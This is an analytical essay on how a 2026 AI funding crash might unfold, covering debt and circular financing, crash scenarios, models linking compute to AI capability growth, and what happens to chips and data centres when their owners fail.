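# Who would keep building AI after a funding crash, and with what safety practices

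## How AI development is paid for and what a funding crash would cut

A funding crash in artificial intelligence (AI) would be a sharp, lasting fall in the money that investors and lenders are willing to put into the technology. The research firm Gartner expects companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030 (Dina 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). The newsletter essay *AI* (Parekh 2026) puts the build-out at 3.6% of US economic output, compared with peaks of 2.2% for the railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms boom. Much of the money now comes from outside the companies that spend it, and in the autumn of 2026 some of those companies found it harder to raise.

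### What the money buys

Frontier developers are the few organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest current level of ability. Their largest expense is compute, which means both the computing work and the hardware that does it. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

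Developers use some of their compute for research, testing ideas in many smaller runs before the long final run that produces a new model. This work earns nothing until there is a product to sell. They use the rest to run finished models for customers, and both the cost and the income from this grow with use. Developers also pay for staff and for data, which includes text licences and fees for specialists who write and grade examples. Researchers often receive a large part of their pay in shares, so a fall in the company's value automatically reduces their pay.

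A developer short of cash would probably cut research compute first. It can postpone or shrink its next training run, and it can stop hiring, but it can hardly stop serving the customers who bring in its income.

Safety work draws on the same budget. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them, and the testing takes staff and compute. Independent evaluators, which test models or investigate incidents from outside the developer, need their own funding and the developer's cooperation. Funding also affects whether developers release open weights, which means publishing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Those that do need another way to recover the cost of training.

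Chips already installed would keep working, whoever ended up owning them. A crash most directly threatens data centres not yet built and the larger training runs that would have used them.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently, a handful of rich companies paid for most AI development. Many were hyperscalers, very large cloud companies with other sources of profit, such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* said hyperscalers had largely paid for AI infrastructure from their own cash, but that was already changing. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published that December, cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of spending over five years and expected about half of it to come from external financing, mostly debt. By October 2026, even Meta was reporting that $2.1 billion more cash had gone out than come in, according to Osmonbekov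 (2026), in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*.

Developers without a wealthy parent company rely first on revenue from subscriptions and from fees that businesses pay for each use of a model. When that revenue falls short, they sell shares. Cloud companies buy many of these shares and get some of the money back, because the developers they invest in rent computing power from them.

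Debt enters further down the supply chain, where companies build data centres and buy chips. Some of these companies are neoclouds, which borrow to buy AI chips, rent them out, and have little other income. Their lenders want security, which may be a claim on the chips or on a contract in which a customer with good credit promises to pay rent for years. Builders often set up a separate company to own a single data centre and borrow against it. Morgan Stanley estimates that secured borrowing makes up about 30% of AI-related debt. Security can greatly reduce the interest rate. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, pays about 7% on nearly all of its debt because most of its customers have top credit ratings, while buyers of its unsecured bonds want 15% or 16%.

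Finally, some suppliers fund their own customers, an arrangement usually known as circular financing. Parekh describes the example of SB Energy, a data-centre builder mostly owned by SoftBank. The chipmaker Nvidia has backed it and is likely to sell it chips. OpenAI has also backed it, and accounts for most of the $430 billion of future revenue it has under contract. SB Energy needs $174 billion to build what it has promised in those contracts and has not yet completed a data centre.

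### How a fall in one company's value reaches the others

In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a tenth of a developer, which values the developer at $100 billion. The developer signs a five-year contract to rent computing from a neocloud for $8 billion a year. The neocloud borrows $25 billion against the contract, which has a face value of $40 billion, and spends $20 billion of the loan on chips from the same chipmaker. The chipmaker has now paid out $10 billion and booked $20 billion in sales.

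Suppose investors then decide that the developer is worth only $50 billion. The chipmaker's stake immediately loses $5 billion in value. The developer had planned to pay next year's rent by selling another tenth of itself, but that sale would now raise only $5 billion, which is $3 billion less than it needs. The neocloud's lenders begin to doubt the contract they took as security, so they ask for 15% interest on the next loan instead of 7%. That would add $2 billion a year to the cost of borrowing another $25 billion. The neocloud cancels its next order of chips. The chipmaker loses those sales, its shares fall, and it has less to invest in the next customer. Throughout this, the chips keep working, and the developer may not lose any users.

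A halved valuation would do little more than embarrass the developer if its own customers cover most of the $8 billion rent, but if new investors cover most of it, the loss spreads through the whole financing loop. Outsiders often cannot tell who is covering the rent. The Bank of England said that joint ventures, special-purpose companies and circular financing can obscure who bears the risk, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

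### Whether the spending can be repaid

The best-known argument that AI revenue cannot cover the spending on data centres comes from Gartner (2026). Gartner calculates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It forecasts that AI sales to businesses and consumers will bring them no more than $3.6 trillion. In *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, Hong (2026) reports that this leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion, that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of spending by the end of 2030, and that they would not earn a 12% return until the end of 2032 at the earliest. One reason for the gap is that most companies that sell AI products rent their computing, so Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own significant infrastructure.

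Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, so $3.6 trillion would repay less than half of it even if investors wanted no profit instead of a 12% return. However, much of this shortfall comes from ending the count in 2030. Annual spending approaches $2 trillion by then in this forecast, and chips bought in 2030 will have earned almost nothing by the end of that year. The revenue count may also be too narrow, because a count of AI sales could easily miss the extra advertising revenue a company earns by using its chips to place advertisements better. The warning about write-downs also assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace, but they can stop.

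The opposite case rests on how fast the business is growing. Citi put the hyperscalers' combined backlog (orders signed but not yet paid for) at about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, up 151% in a year, according to the Software Strategies Blog. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to late July was $89 billion, up 117%. The backlog is better evidence than Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia's sales are the spending that somebody has to recoup. But the backlog still consists of promises. Some customers will need outside money to keep theirs, and some contracts let the customer withdraw. Anthropic, for instance, can leave a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is delayed, according to Parekh.

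The hyperscalers' own accounts are stronger evidence. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly operating earnings have risen by $323 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026), a Chinese market report. The new debt therefore equals little more than one year of the extra earnings. But these are earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). They leave out depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out or becoming outdated, which is one of the largest costs for companies that buy chips by the hundred thousand. The same report forecasts that the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, will fall to a low of minus $200 billion in 2027 before recovering.

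Both sides could be right, because revenue can grow very fast and still arrive too late for a borrower whose loan falls due in 2028. A hyperscaler can wait, because income from search, shopping or office software covers the interest in the meantime. A company whose only business is AI has to refinance on whatever terms it can get. The evidence that the spending will pay for itself is good for hyperscalers but rather thin for companies that depend on AI alone.

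### The squeeze of autumn 2026

Companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September, a fall of about 80%, according to Morgan Stanley figures that many reports repeated in October. The fullest account of the bank's analysis is by 高, in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车* ("AI bond sales suddenly brake in September"), an article on a Chinese financial news site. In September no AI borrower sold bonds in the US investment-grade market, where companies with sound credit ratings borrow.

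Morgan Stanley called this a pause rather than a retreat. It said that companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, that new data centres were running into trouble over permits, power and politics, and that interest rates had risen so quickly that some projects needed to renegotiate their terms. September's borrowing fits this explanation fairly well. About $14 billion of the month's total was leveraged finance, or borrowing by companies with weaker credit, and SoftBank alone sold about $10 billion of high-yield bonds. The borrowers missing from the US market that month had stronger credit and had already raised a great deal. If lenders had become wary of AI itself, the weaker borrowers would probably have dropped out first.

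The yearly totals do not look like a collapse either. Issuance reached $466 billion by the end of September, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025. In June, Morgan Stanley had forecast nearly $570 billion for the full year, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). Even a slow last quarter would bring the total close to that forecast. In late November, EconoTimes reported one estimate of $599 billion for 2026 and a Federal Reserve measure that had passed $680 billion by October. These totals use different definitions, so subtracting one from another gives no reliable figure for borrowing in October or November.

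The signs were worse in October than in September. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that financiers were starting to openly doubt that the spending could pay off soon. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) found Wall Street divided over whether this was another false alarm. Elon Musk wrote that debt markets were almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk is not a neutral source, because SpaceX competes for the same loans and, by his account, already had its own. CoreWeave replied that lenders distinguish speculative projects from companies with signed contracts and creditworthy customers.

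On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. The Bank estimated that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Including leases, guarantees and other commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, the Bank put these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. It did not predict a crash, and it said that AI investment had supported global growth and that spillovers between markets had so far been limited.

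### Why a crash can come while the technology advances

Lenders care whether a particular borrower will pay on a particular date, and a borrower can miss a payment even while AI models improve. Researchers often track AI progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons could keep lengthening while competition pushes down the price of each task, which would benefit users but not the owners of data centres. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same ability with less compute, helps whoever trains the next model but may hurt a company that borrowed on the assumption that compute would stay scarce.

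Borrowing costs can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In its November report, the Bank of England attributed higher interest rates partly to energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East, and noted that government bond yields had reached near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. AI companies compete with those governments for the same savings.

The Federal Reserve has compared the AI build-out with the broadband boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when many of the companies that laid the fibre went bankrupt but internet traffic kept growing. The comparison holds for the neoclouds, which have borrowed heavily to build ahead of their income, but it fits the hyperscalers less well. Morgan Stanley puts the debt of the strongest hyperscalers at about 1.3 times a year's earnings. The hyperscalers also have profits from other businesses to fall back on, and the telecoms builders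 had nothing comparable.

### Three sizes of crash

In a mild crash, AI share prices fall steeply but spending on computing keeps growing. By December 2026 some of these falls had happened, though unevenly. CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of its market value in one week of October and then recovered part of it, and the Bank of England described repeated swings in how much investors expected AI companies to earn. Spending showed no sign of falling. Morgan Stanley expected six of the largest spenders to invest about $1.4 trillion in 2027, while other analysts forecast $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

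A moderate crash begins when companies with no large income outside AI can no longer borrow or raise money, while rich companies carry on. Parts of this had happened by December. SB Energy had put its share offering on hold, and a data-centre executive told the *Financial Times* that finance had become much harder to find. Somewhat larger companies were also affected. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that an $18 billion loan for a data-centre project of the software company Oracle was quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. But funding was still available. CoreWeave borrowed another $4.2 billion in September, and 中财网 described investors at the end of November as more cautious about collateral, leases and whether projects would be finished, which suggests they were still lending. The position in December is best described as a partial moderate crash, in which weaker companies were paying more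 for funding but could still get it.

In a severe crash, total spending on AI computing stops growing or falls for two years or more. No such crash had begun. The closest thing to a warning was that at least 47 large US data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused during 2026, and the research firm Bernstein judged only about 35% of the planned pipeline credible, by Parekh's account. But missing grid connections and local opposition could hold spending down even if lenders were still willing to lend, and the companies affected would still have their cash and customers. A severe crash would require the hyperscalers themselves to cut back. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), an essay by a corporate bond manager at the investment firm Invesco, argues that credit may determine the pace of AI's growth. If so, 2027 is the year to watch, because the hyperscalers' free cash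 flow should then be at its lowest and their need for outside funding at its greatest.

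## How far AI progress would slow if spending fell

A funding crash would slow AI research mainly by slowing the growth of compute, so the size of the effect depends on how closely ability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model of that link. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. The paper's model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve that of time horizons.

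### From compute to time horizon

The model starts with the ability of a single trained system:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon and C is the training compute. A is an algorithmic multiplier, which triples if better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a third of the compute. Researchers call the product of A and C effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon.

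Another equation describes how fast methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that a developer spends on experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. β is greater than zero, which means that ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in A takes more experimental compute than the one before. Economists use equations of this form to describe research in general, usually with the number of researchers in place of E.

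If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Assume also that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon that follows a 1% rise in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β at OpenAI to be about 0.95. Those values give a multiplier of roughly 0.9, so the time horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 fits this fairly well, since the two trends have nearly the same slope.

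The formula works only if γ stays constant as models grow. If it does, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for models that one developer built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for other developers' models. The paper checks this on two families of open-weight models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The fit gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but used one slope for all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

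This evidence is useful but limited, because it comes from two model families and most of the time horizons are estimates from ordinary benchmarks. It tests only the link from compute to ability. The equation for how methods improve, which matters just as much in a crash, is assumed. A slightly curved line fits the data even better, with an R² of 0.972. If the curve is real, each extra unit of compute adds less ability than the last, and a slowdown causes longer delays.

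Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In this forecast, AI can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years compared with the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slower period. These delays would occur even without a crash, if OpenAI carries out its plans.

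### A worked example

A month has about 21 working days, so going from one-day tasks to one-month tasks takes 4.4 doublings of the time horizon. At seven months per doubling, that is about 31 months. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is about 61 months.

Suppose spending stops growing. A developer could still buy more computing each year because chips improve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, estimate that the same money buys about 1.4 times as much each year. OpenAI's compute had been growing roughly 3.3 times a year, about as fast as the time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4 times a year is 28% as fast. If the time horizon slowed to match, it would double about every 25 months and take about nine years to go from a day to a month.

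But the seven-month figure is out of date. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt estimates that the doubling time had fallen from a historical 210 days to about 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's chart at four months.

| What happens to compute | If time horizons had been doubling every 7 months | If they had been doubling every 4 months |
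|---|---|---|
| Growth continues as before | 31 months | 18 months |
| Growth rate halves | 61 months | 35 months |
| Spending freezes and only chips improve | 109 months | 62 months |

A mild crash corresponds to the top row, since spending on computing keeps growing. The bottom row corresponds to the least extreme form of a severe crash. In a moderate crash, rich companies stay near the top row, while companies that have lost their funding drop to the bottom row or below it.

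The delays in the four-month column are based on the assumption that all AI progress still comes from compute, and that compute now produces more progress than it used to. If something else caused part of the recent speed-up, that part might continue after a crash, and the true delays would be shorter.

The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the time horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the arrival date by about five months if the four-month pace continued and by about 17 months if spending froze.

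Some doublings of the task length AI can handle are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Models passed through that range during the years used to estimate the seven-month doubling trend, so the trend may understate how long it will take to get from day-long tasks to month-long ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

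### What a sudden cut would do

The proportional formula describes a steady state, so it does not hold if compute falls suddenly. It implies that A would shrink along with the number of experiments, but a developer that loses chips still has the methods it already developed. The underlying equation avoids this problem, because A keeps rising as long as E is above zero.

The arithmetic is easiest if λ and β both equal 1, which is close to the estimated ratio of 0.95. Each unit of experimental compute then adds the same amount to A, so progress stops entirely only if experiments stop. Suppose A had been tripling every year and a developer suddenly loses half its experimental compute. A then rises each year by about 55% of its level at the time of the cut, reaching 1.55 times that level after one year, 2.1 times after two and 2.65 times after three. Without the cut, it would have reached 27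 times that level after three years.

Halving the training compute as well would have a more visible effect. A new model would at first have half the effective compute of the old one and would be worse, so the developer would keep selling the old one. A new model could not match it until A had doubled, which takes almost two years.

A developer could avoid most of that standstill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. A company with that split could lose half its compute and still train its next model at full size by cutting experiments by 56% instead of 50%. New models would keep improving, and algorithmic progress would be only slightly slower than if the company had spread the cut evenly.

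If spending froze, progress would slow only gradually. With λ equal to 1, the growth rate of A falls halfway to its new, lower level in the time experimental compute takes to double. That doubling takes seven months at the old rate and about two years when only chips improve. Accounting for this lag shortens the nine years in the example to a little over seven. Old chips also keep working alongside new ones. If a developer has been buying several times more computing each year, most of its stock is recent, and one more year of purchases at a flat budget could nearly double it. A freeze would therefore slow progress much less in its first two years than the table suggests.

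### Whether compute is really the bottleneck

The model's most questionable assumption is that better methods depend only on experimental compute, which leaves out researchers. An appendix to the paper adds them, with staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year and labour counting for about two thirds of the research input. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference disappears if a crash also slows hiring, as it probably would.

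AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference, because they become more numerous and more capable as AI progresses. Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the field is to that point, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they think it has been rising.

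At 9%, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain acceleration on its own. An improvement in methods makes AI researchers better, which leads to a further improvement 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original. This makes progress much faster, but in the long run progress still depends on growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff. If those inputs stop growing, the extra improvements shrink along with the original ones. Above 15%, a funding crash could slow progress without ending the acceleration.

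That estimate dates from September 2026, and newer evidence suggests that AI is now contributing more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also reports that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

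The estimate is imprecise. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the trend included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Some forecasters have nevertheless changed their minds sharply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the use of AI has by itself made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring AI so good that a company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers. Their simplest methods extend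 recent trends from a period when developers' compute was growing very fast.

In its own tests, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI remains much better at running experiments than at deciding which are worth running, human judgement will limit progress, and adding more AI labour will help less and less.

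AI systems that do research also need chips. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running its own models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI takes over research work, developers spend on compute some of what they would have spent on wages. A developer with less compute would have to choose between running experiments and running the AI systems that design them. The main uncertainty is how well one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure this, but it was inconclusive.

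METR's findings are strong evidence that progress can speed up without a matching rise in the growth of compute, which a strictly proportional model does not allow, but much weaker evidence that progress would keep its new speed if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute has not stopped growing. The delays in the table are therefore best read as estimates that assume AI takes over little more of the research than it does now. A crash early in 2027 might delay the point at which AI can sustain the acceleration, while a crash after that point would slow the improvement of methods much less.

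### Whether small developers would catch up

If the leaders slow down, smaller developers might be expected to close the gap. The *Meek Models* paper argues that they would do so even without a crash. It measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and uses a standard scaling law:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce a model's loss below 1.7. The part of the loss above 1.7 falls by only about 30% each time compute rises tenfold, so a developer that starts with a low loss has little left to gain.

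In the model, everyone benefits from chips that improve 1.4 times a year and methods that improve 2.8 times a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.57 times a year, while the small developer, the "meek" one, spends the same amount every year. If both start with C₀ of compute, the gap in loss after t years is

1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

With a starting budget of $1,000, which buys roughly 10^20 FLOP, the gap widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then narrows to about 0.09 after ten. By then, the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much, but the extra spending gains it very little.

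The evidence supports part of this argument. Gundlach and colleagues found that models available at a fixed low price per unit of text were quickly catching up with the best models on a standard benchmark. Their data on developers with a fixed training budget were inconclusive, though the gap looked constant or even growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A model's performance on a task has no obvious limit like the one on how well it can imitate human text.

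How far small developers lag behind the leader depends heavily on the measure. If γ is 0.45, as in the time-horizon model, a developer with 1% of the leader's compute always has about an eighth of the leader's time horizon. Its models can do one-hour tasks when the leader's can do eight-hour tasks, and one-month tasks when the leader's can do eight-month tasks. Meanwhile, the gap in loss between them shrinks. Both results can hold because a tiny difference in error rates adds up over a long task. *Meek Models* itself finds that the leaders' advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps. Small developers would probably catch up on short, routine work long before they caught up on projects that take weeks.

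If a crash froze the leaders' spending, the gap in loss between them and smaller developers would close faster, and cheap second-hand chips might help some of the smaller ones. But the leaders also produce many of the better methods that smaller developers adopt, so a severe crash would slow the improvement in methods. The *Meek Models* equation omits this effect because it assumes that methods improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone.

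### Gains that appear only at large scale

The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better methods may be wrong. The figure of 2.8 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. All three *Meek Models* researchers later joined a larger team that tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the team removed modern components from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The components they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. The total was still below 100 times after they added estimates from other research for what they could not test.

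They then trained models of different sizes and found that the largest gains depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 8 times more efficient than the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one. Extending that trend to 2023 compute levels gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for balancing model size against training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. At very small scales, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

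If this is right, small developers have gained much less from a decade of research than the headline figure implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from the same line of work that methods improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. With those rates in the *Meek Models* equation, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.36 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it is still about 0.25 instead of 0.09.

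The finding also suggests that a severe crash would slow frontier progress more than we would otherwise expect. If most measured progress came from using scale-dependent methods with ever more compute, freezing compute would prevent much further progress even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate. Researchers might also overlook good ideas, because a method that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

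There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 rests on a very long extrapolation, and the study leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since. Ho and colleagues found negligible changes in how performance scales with compute, but they fitted curves to results that others had published, in which compute and calendar time rose together. Gundlach and colleagues varied the design and the compute directly, so their experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, though not of how large it is at the frontier.

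Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that methods may favour large scale because researchers developed them while compute was growing. A laboratory that expects several times more compute next year has little reason to look for tricks that help only at its present size. After a severe crash, it would have strong reason to look for them, and smaller developers could use what it found. Nobody has been able to test this, because the compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

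## What happens to the chips and data centres of owners who fail

When the owner of a data centre goes bankrupt, somebody else usually buys the machines for less than the owner paid and keeps them running. This happened to railways and telecoms networks after their funding crashes. AI chips lose value much faster than track or cable, so a buyer would have less time to profit from them.

### Railways and fibre

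Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology bubbles, considers the British railway mania of the 1840s the largest in history, measured by real investment relative to the size of the economy. Transformer interviewed him for *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, which reports that railway companies underestimated the cost of their lines and the time needed to build them. Many investors lost everything. But the lines earned enough to cover their running costs, so hardly any fell out of use, and Britain was left with a rail network far ahead of any other country's.

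In the late 1990s, telecoms companies believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Odlyzko noticed at the time that it was only doubling. Over three years, tenfold growth multiplies traffic by 1,000 and doubling multiplies it by eight, so a network built for tenfold growth would have 125 times the capacity it needed.

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) reports that US companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre, and that 85% to 95% of it sat unused at the peak. The spare capacity took about a decade to absorb, even though traffic that doubles every year should fill a network that is one-tenth used in little more than three years. Better optical equipment probably explains much of the difference, since it let each fibre carry more traffic. Algorithmic progress could prolong a glut of AI chips in the same way, by letting each chip serve more users.

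WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network builders, went bankrupt, and the cable companies that survived lost 90% or more of their peak value. Global Crossing's network had cost more than $15 billion to build, according to Feeley's financial commentary *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026). After creditors cut about $11 billion of debt and preferred stock to $200 million, the state-linked company Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business in December 2003. Those terms value the whole company, including debt, at about $600 million, or 4% of what the network had cost. By then, Goswami writes, bandwidth had become so cheap that companies could build data-hungry businesses nobody could have afforded before.

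### How far the comparison holds

AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years, according to Shane Greenstein, a Harvard Business School economist interviewed by Transformer. He adds that their chips are poorly suited to storage, backup and most other ordinary computing, and that many of the sites are far from users. By contrast, the land a railway company buys between two cities is still valuable a century later. Much of the cost of a fibre network goes into digging ducts, which last for decades and let an owner replace the cable inside fairly cheaply.

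Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, compares AI data centres to expensive steel or hydroelectric plants and argues that they are not infrastructure in the same sense as railways. Railways gave factories access to customers in distant towns, whereas a data centre makes a product and sells it over an internet that already exists. This is a good reason to expect fewer benefits for the rest of the economy than railways or fibre brought. It is little help in judging whether the machines would outlast their owners, because a steel plant can keep making steel through its owner's bankruptcy.

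Distance from users is the weakest of Greenstein's objections. A reader replied to the Transformer article that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. The journey therefore adds about a tenth to the wait, which matters for live voice or translation but little else, and it doesn't affect training because no users are involved.

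Buildings and power connections should also keep their value much longer than chips. Feeley expects most of what lenders recover from a failed neocloud to come from its powered site. A buyer who takes over a working grid connection avoids a wait that it could not skip just by paying more. Feeley notes that the median US power project completed in 2025 had taken 61 months from requesting a connection to commercial operation, but those projects supply electricity, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long a data centre waits.

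Another difference between AI computing and fibre is that most of the fibre was idle when the telecoms companies failed, while AI chips were so scarce in early 2026 that customers struggled to rent them. Goswami argues that the industry can be short of chips for today's work and still be building more than its revenue justifies. If so, a glut would appear only as the new data centres opened.

### What the chips rent for

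The best-documented AI chip is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives its average rent as $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.84 in October 2025, a fall of 57%. The price of one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many analysts had expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models.

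Prices have changed a lot since then. In early September, H100s rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("Even Nvidia's old H100 is scarce") (정, 2026). The newer H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200, newer still, for $6.75. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The completed rentals are the better guide because they show what customers paid.

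These sources measure different things, so their figures do not form a single price series. But 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) ("Nvidia's shares halve while rents for older chips rise 60%") confirms that prices rose. It reports that H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to late November, even though Nvidia's shares had fallen by almost half since October.

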